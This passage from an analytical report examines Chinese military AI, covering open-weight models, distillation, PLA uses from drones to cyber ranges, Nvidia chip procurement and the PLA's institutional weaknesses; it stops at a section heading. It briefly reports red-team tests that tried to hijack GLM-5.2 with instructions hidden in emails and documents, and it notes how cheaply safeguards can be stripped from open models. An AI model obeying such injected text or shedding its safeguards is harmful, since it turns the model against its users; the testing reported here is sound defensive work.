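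For many military tasks, though, the gap matters less than the test scores suggest. The Pentagon lists three uses for language models: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions to help commanders decide, and tailoring propaganda to its audience. An officer who needs a summary of 200 pages gains little from a model that can also do original mathematics. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

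Hacking is the clearest exception, because a slightly better model may find a way in that the other misses. On 41 exploit-building tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. Yet UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025. Both findings can be right, because American models have improved so quickly at hacking that a few months make a large difference.

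### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers train their models with much less computing power than American developers do. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, compares the largest known training runs of 2025. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times as many as the roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

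Much of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Kimi K3 has 896 specialised parts, called experts, but uses only 16 for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters at a time.

Applying the first section's rules of thumb to only the parameters in use gives a rough estimate of what this saves. Suppose Zhipu used 10 trillion tokens and 10,000 H100s, as in the earlier example, though its actual training run may have been longer.

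| | If GLM-5.2 used all its parameters | Using 40 billion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Time on 10,000 H100s | 129 days | 7 days |
| Operations to write 1,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹³ |

GLM-5.2's sparse design needs about a nineteenth of the computing that a model using all 744 billion parameters every time would need. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because the full model would probably perform better. Engineers have an informal rule for estimating the size of an equivalent ordinary model, which is to multiply the total parameters by the active parameters and take the square root. By that rule, GLM-5.2 should perform like an ordinary model with about 170 billion parameters, which would need roughly four times as much computing.

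Sparse models save less memory than computing, because the chips still have to hold every expert in case the next token needs it. Storing the parameters at lower precision reduces the memory needed. At 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 1,490 gigabytes and needs 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At 8 bits it fits on ten, and at 4 bits on five. These counts exclude the memory needed for users' text. Such coarse rounding can make a model less accurate. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot reduced this loss by training Kimi K3 with 4-bit parameters during the later stages.

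The third method reduces the computation needed for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. In the original design, the model compares every token with all those before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Zhipu has adopted, first makes a quick pass to find the most relevant earlier tokens and then does the full comparison only with those. If it chose 2,000 out of 100,000, the full comparison would take one-fiftieth of the work. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 attention layers, Moonshot instead uses a running summary of fixed size, so the work in those layers grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

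American developers use most of these methods too. Luong notes that mixture-of-experts designs are now standard in leading models everywhere, and Chinese laboratories publish their improvements for anyone to copy. Efficiency therefore helps China make up for a lack of chips, but it can't offset an American advantage in computing power for long. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, five times as many as ByteDance's AI team and more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek.

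Chinese models may also be losing their price advantage. In January, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to Luong. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Prices also depend on profits and subsidies, so they are only a rough guide to the computing involved. Chinese models can also lose part of their per-token savings by generating more tokens. GLM-5.2 produced 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for the previous version.

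American developers also increasingly use their own models to do AI research. At Anthropic, the share of model-development work that Claude led under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, Huxiu reports. If this speeds up research as much as the companies hope, being six months behind will be a bigger disadvantage for Chinese developers than it used to be.

### How much did China copy?

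Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did to make smaller versions of R1. The dispute is about Chinese developers distilling American models without permission.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The joint House report of November 2026 finds that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees' chairmen cite federal investigations into the use of fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request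 comes from. The report also criticises American firms for helping to supply Chinese developers with training data.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) agrees that the distillation campaigns are serious and that Washington should prevent them. But he told Congress in April that they don't fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far. Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

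The efficiency methods support his view. Claude's answers don't reveal how Anthropic designed its attention layers, so DeepSeek could hardly have extracted its sparse attention from them. American researchers can also read the Chinese papers and test the methods themselves.

If each of the 16 million copied exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max. That is far too little to teach a model most of what it knows. But developers can use such material late in training, when a small number of good examples can greatly improve how a model plans long tasks or uses tools. The committees could therefore be right about some of the most valuable skills even if Chan is right about the models as a whole.

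The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly on the hardest hacking tasks. A model trained on another model's answers may struggle with problems unlike those its developers asked about. But a shortage of computing power for training on long tasks could produce the same weakness.

A better test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs, but no developer has an obvious reason to publish the result. American companies have begun to block distillation more aggressively, so Chinese progress over the next year may give some indication of how much it depends on distillation. But the chip controls have tightened at the same time, so it will be difficult to tell which change caused any slowdown.

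### Why open weights matter to an army

Chinese developers publish their models partly to win users. Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Luong argues that wide use helps the developers improve the next version. She leaves open whether China chose this approach or adopted it because it lacked chips. According to the House report, some developers have introduced stricter licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

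Open-weight models appeal to armed forces mainly because they give the user control. A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company manages, so the supplier can refuse a request or close the account. With an open-weight model, the user copies the parameters onto its own machines and needs no further contact with the developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, downloading the model from Hugging Face and running it on its own cloud servers. A military contractor could run such a model on a network with no internet connection, as requested in some PLA tenders.

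When a military runs the model locally, secret documents never leave the building and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. The military can also train it further on its own data. The House committees say that removing the developer's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. But organisations that run the model locally are themselves responsible for access controls, monitoring and security tests, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

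The best Chinese model isn't always available to download. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index in October, Moonshot had not yet published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. The best Chinese models that anyone could download scored only 32, which was 26 points behind the American leader (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). The PLA could presumably ask Moonshot for an early copy, but it would then need the company's cooperation.

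Publishing a model also gives it to China's rivals. Taiwan's armed forces or a small NATO member could run GLM-5.2 on a rack of Nvidia chips, and criminals can use it too. The House report describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 by an attacker who used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An open-weight model therefore gives the PLA no exclusive advantage, although the PLA may have the chips, data and engineers to get more out of it than a smaller force could.

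Western militaries may still avoid Chinese models. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how these models behave, and a hidden weakness could be disastrous in a command system. The PLA has less reason to distrust a Chinese developer, but an opponent with a copy of the same model can secretly search for inputs that trick it. When CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails and documents, none of the publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood fewer attempts than the American closed models did. The PLA could change its copy enough to defeat some of these attacks, but it would have to find the weaknesses first.

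## What does the Chinese military use AI for, and how much computing does that take?

The PLA has asked for AI in nearly every kind of military work, from steering drones to writing medical records, but there is little public evidence that its units use these systems routinely. Most known uses can run on a single chip or server, and the export controls hardly affect them. The controls matter more for large simulations, training big models and running thousands of AI agents at once.

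The evidence for each use of AI has one of four levels of strength. A use is researched if engineers have only described it in a paper or patent, tendered if a PLA unit has invited bids for it, tested if someone has tried it in an exercise or simulation, and fielded if PLA units have the system as regular equipment.

In one of the broadest checks, Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025. CTech's *China's next-generation weapons* reports the results. Reuters could not establish whether all the products they described had been built, and the extent of their deployment is a state secret. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters also could not verify every tender that the Jamestown Foundation had collected for its study of the military use of DeepSeek.

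### Drones, robots and swarms

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If the drone carries its own chip and a small vision model, it can keep following a target after the link fails. Drones in a swarm exchange their positions and divide targets among themselves, so one operator can direct many of them.

A model that runs on a drone has to be small enough for the drone's chip, and Chinese researchers often use distillation to shrink it. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a second Reuters review, which covered more than 80 papers and patents. In one 2024 paper, summarised in MyJoyOnline's copy of the story, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyse live video and help with navigation and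 targeting when communications were cut.

In the 2025 review, Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Beihang University, for example, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, meaning drones and light aircraft. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* cites research on lethal swarms for urban warfare, particularly in a war over Taiwan.

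The PLA has at least tested armed ground robots. State media have published pictures of armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that could scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not tell whether anyone had supplied them. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it says can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Norinco advertises the P60 as powered by DeepSeek. A large language model is poorly suited to steering at that speed, so DeepSeek is more plausibly used to interpret orders or plan tasks.

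The Decoder describes the September 2025 parade in Beijing as centred on unmanned vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft. The PLA certainly has many drones in service, but it is much less clear how many can choose a target or coordinate an attack without an operator, because a parade does not demonstrate these abilities.

### Recognising targets and fusing sensor data

A target recognition model marks objects in an image, such as a destroyer or a missile launcher. Data fusion then compares reports from different sensors. If a radar contact, a radio signal and a shape in a satellite image were in the same place at the same time, they probably came from the same ship. A commander sees one track on the map instead of three and has a better idea of what it represents.

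In June 2025, the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system that detects targets in satellite and aerial images, using a model trained on Nvidia A100s. Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems to Norinco's vehicles, claimed in a promotional white paper that its Huawei-based technology could identify targets from satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft. This claim needs some caution because the company was promoting its own services.

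The best evidence of testing comes from the Academy of Military Sciences, whose researchers ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines, according to MyJoyOnline. Simulated data is cleaner than data collected at sea, where weather, decoys and jamming cause errors in both the sensors and the model.

The public evidence on fusion consists mostly of tenders. One PLA request was for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location". Probasco and colleagues also found many requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines, which fits the PLA's concern with carriers approaching Taiwan. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission devoted a chapter of its 2026 report to China's efforts to narrow the American undersea advantage.

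Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* examines PLA patent applications for generative AI that processes satellite images, extracts events from documents and drafts intelligence reports. Recorded Future judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" built such tools using both foreign and Chinese language models. An intelligence office could try them without waiting for a new weapon.

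### Decision support and war-gaming

Decision-support systems show commanders what is happening, predict what might happen next and suggest what to do. At the strategic level, the PLA has asked for tools that collect news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest and political tension. At the tactical level, it has asked for help choosing targets and allocating forces. Probasco and colleagues describe one request for a network connecting reconnaissance units with supporting fire, which would shorten the time between finding a target and shooting at it.

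The PLA has also begun to name the language models it wants to use. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek, according to IANS. The request was for development equipment, so the command system was presumably not yet close to finished.

One of the most widely repeated claims about Chinese military AI concerns war-gaming. In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is strange because 48 hours would give the planners only about 17 seconds per scenario. The computer would also have assessed 208 scenarios a second. If DeepSeek had written just 100 tokens about each, it would have needed to produce almost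 21,000 tokens a second. Ordinary simulation software probably ran the scenarios, while DeepSeek set them up or summarised the results.

AI for war-gaming and decision support is at the stage of tenders and laboratory tests. Simulation is one of the few uses where quality depends heavily on the amount of computing, because planners can always change another assumption and run the simulated battle again.

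### Cyber operations

A language model can help a hacker search software for flaws, write an exploit and plan the next step after breaking in. It can help a defender in similar ways. On 10 July 2026 the PLA issued a notice for a cyber range, an isolated network where personnel practise attacking and defending computers. In the notice, the PLA specified DeepSeek and called for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees that published the record identified no real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

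The tool requested in May 2026 would run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an isolated network and be used to develop software and AI agents. The isolation protects secrets but makes it harder to install updates or borrow more computing power when demand rises.

Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, decided that outside models were unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model to run inside military networks. They trained it on summaries of software code that they had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 runs on computers that OpenAI or its partners control, this method protects secrets only if the code the researchers sent it contained nothing sensitive.

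Some of the hardware requests have little to do with AI. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that a military cyber unit in Beijing requested four servers with A100 chips in January 2024. The servers had to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. Each guess is independent, so a larger number of slower chips can do the same work. The analyst who studied the records thought the unit might also use the servers to train an AI system for hacking.

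The PLA has invited bids for AI for cyber operations, and some of its units have experimented with it. Operational use is plausible, because a team can download a model and try it within days. Outsiders could rarely tell, since a successful break-in doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the code.

### Influence operations and surveillance

For influence operations, a model can write posts in many languages, adapt them to different audiences and create fake images or voices. The PLA has published requests for tools to generate deepfakes and tools to detect them. It has also asked for software that recognizes people by their face or walk, and software that recovers deleted data. Probasco and colleagues connect these requests to psychological warfare and to guarding military sites. Many of the same tools would also work for domestic policing.

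North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a model that monitors and moderates social media. This research is more about censorship than foreign propaganda, though the classifier could also sort foreign posts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China.

Writing a few thousand posts a day takes very little computing, and a model from 2024 can do it well. Getting foreigners to read and believe them is harder. No public record shows how often the PLA uses generated material or how well it works.

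### Logistics and medicine

In logistics, AI mostly makes predictions. A model can estimate which engines will soon fail, how much fuel a brigade will need or which road will get a convoy there on time. The Chinese reports that Wang and colleagues collected make logistics one of the best-supported cases of regular use, though nobody outside China has confirmed the reports.

Exovera found that the PLA had bought restricted Nvidia chips through the Logistics Support Department of the Central Military Commission. This does not show what the chips are used for, because a logistics department can buy equipment for other users.

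On 2 July 2026 the PLA sought a system that would run DeepSeek or Qwen locally to help generate medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. Military hospitals can use much the same software as civilian ones, so this seems one of the easier projects to complete. It would save doctors time but do little to change the balance of power with NATO.

### What can run on one chip, and what needs a cluster

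For each use, the table gives the furthest stage that public evidence supports and an estimate of the hardware needed to run it. Training the model usually takes more hardware.

| Use | Furthest stage with public evidence | Hardware needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on drones | Researched and tendered | One small chip on each drone |
| Coordinated swarms | Researched and tendered | A small chip on each drone, perhaps one server for planning |
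| Target recognition at sea | Tested in simulation | A small chip, or one server for satellite images |
| Data fusion | Tendered | One server to a room of servers |
| Decision support | Tendered | One or a few servers |
| Large-scale war-gaming | Tested by researchers, with disputed results | One server to a room of servers |
| Cyber operations | Tendered, with some experiments | One server, or a room for many agents |
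| Influence operations | Tendered | One server |
| Logistics | Reportedly in use by some units | An ordinary computer or one server |
| Medical records | Tendered | One server |

A drone's chip has to be light and use little power. A vision model with 50 million parameters takes up 50 megabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which a phone-class chip can easily handle. Chinese factories make such chips in large numbers, and the chips fall far below the American export thresholds for AI chips.

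Detecting objects in satellite images takes relatively little computing, even at large scale. If each of 500 Chinese satellites sent down 1,000 images a day, each 10,000 pixels square, the total would be 50 trillion pixels a day. A large detection model might use about 250 billion operations on each tile of 640 by 640 pixels, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations for the whole day's images. One H100 can perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at the practical speed used earlier. Detection models often use a chip less efficiently than that, and an analyst may want several models to check each image, but a server with eight chips would still probably be enough. Getting the images to the ground quickly and labelling enough of them for training are more likely to cause delays.

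A large language model also needs a lot of memory. Its size in gigabytes is its parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight, so GLM-5.2 takes up 744 gigabytes at 8 bits and 372 gigabytes at 4 bits. The next table shows whether it fits on a server with eight chips. Live in the Future gives the Ascend 950's memory as 144 gigabytes, but this is an announced specification, and some versions of the chip have less.

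| Chip | Memory of eight chips | Fewest chips at 8 bits | Memory left on eight chips at 8 bits | Memory left at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 640 GB | 10 | Does not fit | 268 GB |
| Nvidia H200 (141 GB) | 1,128 GB | 6 | 384 GB | 756 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (144 GB) | 1,152 GB | 6 | 408 GB | 780 GB |

The remaining memory holds the text each user is working on. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. It would fit on eight H200s or Ascend 950s, but would leave so little memory for users' text that an operator would probably want a second server.

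One server can support a fair-sized headquarters. When many people use GLM-5.2 at once, the chips have to read nearly all its parameters to produce the next token for everyone. Eight H200s can together read about 38,400 gigabytes a second, so they could read the model about 52 times a second if it is stored at 8 bits per parameter. If delays halve that speed, 100 users would each get about 26 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, the version that reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, would give each user about 21 tokens a second. The PLA therefore loses little by using Huawei's chip for this job, provided the software works.

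AI agents increase the computing needed, because they run all day and a staff officer might start dozens of them. A thousand agents working at the same speed as those users would need ten servers, or 80 chips, and a hundred thousand would need 8,000 chips. These estimates are low, since agents often read far more text than they write.

Adapting a finished model to military data usually takes one server as well. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of military text would take 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about three hours on one H100. Building a leading general model from scratch takes a cluster of thousands of chips, but the PLA can use models from DeepSeek or Alibaba instead.

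### Which chips does the PLA ask for?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in November 2026 that PLA-linked units had repeatedly sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025. The stated uses were cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. The commission concluded that Beijing was trying to evade export controls to get the chips that "underpin its intelligentization drive", as quoted by Stan.

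WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, provides a fuller account. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. The New York Times reports that he found more than 500 cases in which military units sought Nvidia chips by name or technical description. The A100, which Washington restricted in 2022, appears in 177 of the records, more than any other model, according to WireScreen. The two accounts may rest partly on the same documents, since Costello's records cover the same years as the commission's and mention some of the same uses.

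Costello's records prove that there was demand for the chips, and a good number show that a supplier agreed to deliver them, but they don't show whether the chips arrived. The records therefore don't fully support Costello's claim that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

Individual orders can be small. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, or about $64,000 each, more than double the price assumed earlier for a licensed H200. The university is one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, and BIS normally refuses licences for it. It works on missiles, but AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that the chips were for its management school.

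In January the university's cybersecurity school had rented two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months. It paid about 441,000 yuan per server, roughly what the management school paid for a single chip. The school wanted them for fine-tuning AI models and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Nvidia had not yet shipped any of the newly licensed H200s, so these chips must either have entered China without a licence or been in a data centre abroad.

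Over seven months, each of those servers could perform about 6 × 10²² operations, assuming an H200 works as fast as an H100. That is 1% of the computing needed to train the 100-billion-parameter model described in the first section. It is plenty to adapt a published model but far too little to train a strong one from scratch.

Military researchers also use Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications over two years from the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons that mentioned A100s, compared with 15 AI-related patents that mentioned Ascends. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation says the PLA increased its use in 2025 of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the shift, and Costello found that sellers often hide American chips inside servers they describe as domestic.

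### Do the controls hold the PLA back?

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". According to Tom's Hardware, he also said that advanced AI systems usually run on at least 100,000 chips, while the numbers in the military's requests are tiny.

The 100,000-chip comparison suits a company that trains and serves a leading model, but not a headquarters that wants to run one on a secure network. Eight chips are enough for that, so a small order can still have military value. But the small size of such orders also supports Rizzo's main argument. If each of the 500 requests in Costello's records was for eight chips, the PLA sought about 4,000 in total. CSIS counts 4.6 million AI accelerators in China, so the requests would be less than 0.1% of the national stock. Secret purchases ten times as large would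 still be less than 1%.

Beijing could presumably give the PLA priority for such a small share. CSET warned in its earlier study *Silicon Twist* that even an embargo on AI chips for all of China might do little to keep them from the military and could harm American interests. This argument is convincing for drones, image recognition, medical records, propaganda and most decision support. Chinese chips can do this work, and if they fall short anywhere, the PLA needs so few American chips that smugglers can supply them.

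Evidence from the PLA's own purchasing suggests that it does not always get what it wants. Even the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, had trouble buying American chips after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders failed, and it had to readvertise them in a different form. Military buyers lowered their technical requirements and turned to shell companies and rented computing. Costello estimates that they took about a year to adapt. "It introduces a lot of friction, makes them compromise, slows them down," he said.

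Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". He may have understated the effect, but PLA officers rarely admit in public that there is one.

McFaul and Bresnick drew on PLA tenders to argue for the controls in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, as Congress debated chip bills in April 2026. According to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, the Pentagon's existing computers were completely unsuited to AI when it began Project Maven in 2017. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* says the PLA needs AI to combine and analyse battlefield information, and argues that this keeps American-designed chips strategically important.

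The PLA's desire for Nvidia chips doesn't show that it needs them, though, since a researcher whose programs already run on CUDA will ask for an A100 to avoid rewriting code. The supporters' argument is stronger for work that keeps improving with more computing power, such as training, simulation and running many agents.

Engineers often use 64-bit numbers to simulate an explosion or the airflow around a missile, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Nvidia's A100 and H100 handle these numbers well, while Huawei designed its Ascend chips mainly for the shorter numbers that AI uses. In April 2026 an institute rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids, according to AsiaOne. For the largest nuclear simulations, the PLA can also use China's own supercomputers, some of which have Chinese processors, so the export controls probably inconvenience university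 laboratories more than the nuclear programme.

Export controls may be a greater obstacle to war-gaming by reinforcement learning. A model that learns by playing both sides of a simulated battle may need millions of games, and each game takes computing for the simulation as well as the model. The PLA could reserve a few thousand Ascend chips for this, but its programmers would have to make Huawei's software run reliably for weeks.

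Export controls constrain the training of large models most, and this affects the PLA mainly through civilian companies. If a shortage of chips keeps DeepSeek six months behind its American rivals, the PLA's copy of DeepSeek is also at least six months behind. The PLA can likewise benefit from help that DeepSeek receives. The House Select Committee on China found that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, and the PLA now uses DeepSeek's models in some of its systems. A chip used only by a civilian company can therefore still help the PLA. This indirect route matters more than the two H200s in Xi'an, and checking the final buyer of each chip doesn't close it.

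Running large numbers of AI agents could become the PLA's biggest use of computing. This would most likely start with hacking, because thousands of agents can each look for a different flaw and only one has to succeed. The Cyberspace Force was already the largest buyer of American AI technology among the services in Costello's records. If it wanted 100,000 agents, it would need at least 8,000 chips. That minimum is under 1% of the Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, but the agents would run on weaker models than the Americans have.

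## What keeps the Chinese military from using AI well?

Few PLA officers have seen combat. The PLA's services are still learning to fight together, and its officers have a reason to hide bad news because they fear the Party's investigators. More chips would solve none of these problems. Foreign specialists and the PLA's own newspaper describe many of the same weaknesses, but nobody has seen the PLA use AI in a war, so analysts can mostly only infer how these weaknesses affect its AI systems.

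### Why a good model is not enough

Suppose a navy is looking for five American warships among 10,000 vessels, using a recognition model that classifies 99% of ships correctly. The model will probably flag all five warships, but also about 100 merchant ships. Only about one alert in 21 will be correct, so an officer who trusts every alert will mostly fire at merchant ships.

A second sensor with the same accuracy and independent errors would cut the false alerts from 100 to about one. But a good decoy may fool both sensors, so the gain would be smaller. If the second sensor belongs to a different service, such as the air force, it helps only when the two services can exchange data quickly in a format both can read.

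Delay matters because the ships are moving. Half an hour after a satellite photographs a warship travelling at 30 knots, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle is only about 67 square kilometres. AI can speed up analysis of the image, but it doesn't shorten an officer's wait for permission to act on it.

Officers also have to know when to overrule the software, which they learn mainly by watching it fail in exercises with jamming, decoys and missing data. Wang and colleagues see this integration as the key to the PLA's plans for intelligentised warfare.

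### "Peace disease"

The fullest recent study of how well the PLA might fight is *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS report dated 16 November 2026. It draws on written sources and on interviews with military personnel and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. Many of them had dealt directly with Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land, but in peacetime. Most did not want to be named, and their governments have reasons to look for Chinese weaknesses. The study also concentrates on weaknesses, to balance a literature that mostly covers China's strengths. The researchers accept that the PLA has improved in almost every area.

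"Peace disease" (和平病) is a Chinese expression for the way decades without war weaken an army's ability to fight. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, has used the term repeatedly since 2018, according to the Taiwanese news report *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋 CSIS：解放軍「和平病」削弱實戰能力* (吳, 2026).

Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have trouble with joint operations, in which several services fight under one plan. The PLA set up standing joint commands in the past decade, which should help, but its institutions and habits are changing more slowly. They also expect trouble with dynamic targeting, which means finding, hitting and assessing targets that nobody had planned for in advance. Observers told them that the Chinese air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones, according to Ma (2026), *China’s military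 suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. Shared data and fast analysis should help most with moving targets, so the PLA has good reason to want AI for this, but it has a lot to fix before AI can provide that help.

According to the study, the PLA exercises meant to make up for missing experience are often scripted, predictable or too easy, and units sometimes falsify the results. One Chinese scholar complained of an insufficient "smell of gunpowder", and Chinese studies have called heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style". A single mistake can also end a career. Pilots in these conditions have little reason to experiment with unfamiliar software, and even less reason to report its failures.

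The study's summary mentions AI only as one of the technologies on which China spends heavily, but its main argument, that equipment doesn't automatically produce fighting power, applies to AI as much as to ships. In a RAND paper, *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, Heath (2025) similarly called China's ability to turn its weapons into combat power "far from proven", which doesn't rule out the PLA fighting well.

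In May 2026, PLA Daily described an exercise in which a Southern Theatre Command pilot locked on to an enemy aircraft, then broke off the attack because a shared data link showed that friendly forces were not yet in position. His unit admitted that it used to care mainly about individual scores, and it now grades training by how much each participant contributes to the whole force. The story is meant to set an example, so the pilot's good judgement proves little, but the admission about scoring is more believable because it is unflattering. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #22* (2026) comments that many of the scenarios in the article would seem rudimentary to American forces. Still, at least some Chinese ships and aircraft can evidently share data, and getting crews to act on it may be harder.

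### Purges at the top, and in procurement

Of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, and he made his career in discipline inspection. On 28 August 2026 China's legislature formally removed Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Liu's department plans operations, so it would presumably be a main user of AI for decision support.

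The vacancies extend well below the commission. Nye and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi's Military*, count 27 posts for full generals and admirals in the PLA and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. Only six have a confirmed holder, and lieutenant generals fill about 20 in an acting capacity. An acting commander is poorly placed to force rival services to share their data.

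Several of the purged men had controlled weapons purchasing. Zhang Youxia ran the Equipment Development Department until 2017, and his successor, Li Shangfu, later became defence minister. Li is accused of abusing his authority over procurement for money and political favours, and in May 2026 he received a suspended death sentence. The purge has also reached manufacturers. In December 2023 China's top political advisory body expelled three defence-industry executives, including the chairman of Norinco, which has since unveiled the DeepSeek-powered P60 vehicle.

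Corruption of this kind can put defective equipment into service and keep better suppliers out, so removing it should help the PLA in the long run. The official reasons Tirk collected for the purges include corruption, disloyalty and damage to the PLA's ability to fight. But Jones and colleagues find it unclear whether the replacements are effective commanders or merely loyal ones.

The clean-up may also make it harder to buy AI. Party inspectors now warn officers about their "social circles", and PLA Daily's example of good conduct is an officer who turns down an invitation from a construction manager. These warnings make sense after so many scandals. But a small AI company with no history in defence needs to talk to officers to learn what they want, and a cautious officer may find it safer to deal with a state conglomerate.

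Foreign specialists disagree about how long the damage from the purge will last. Joel Wuthnow regards the disruption as temporary, according to Lim (2026) in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. He worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may have too little standing to challenge Xi's optimism about a war. Nye and Sun expect recovery to take years, and compare the purge to Stalin's of 1937 and 1938, after which the Red Army suffered enormous losses against Finland. The comparison has limits, since Stalin had hundreds of senior officers shot and his army had to fight almost at once.

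### Slow permission and false reports

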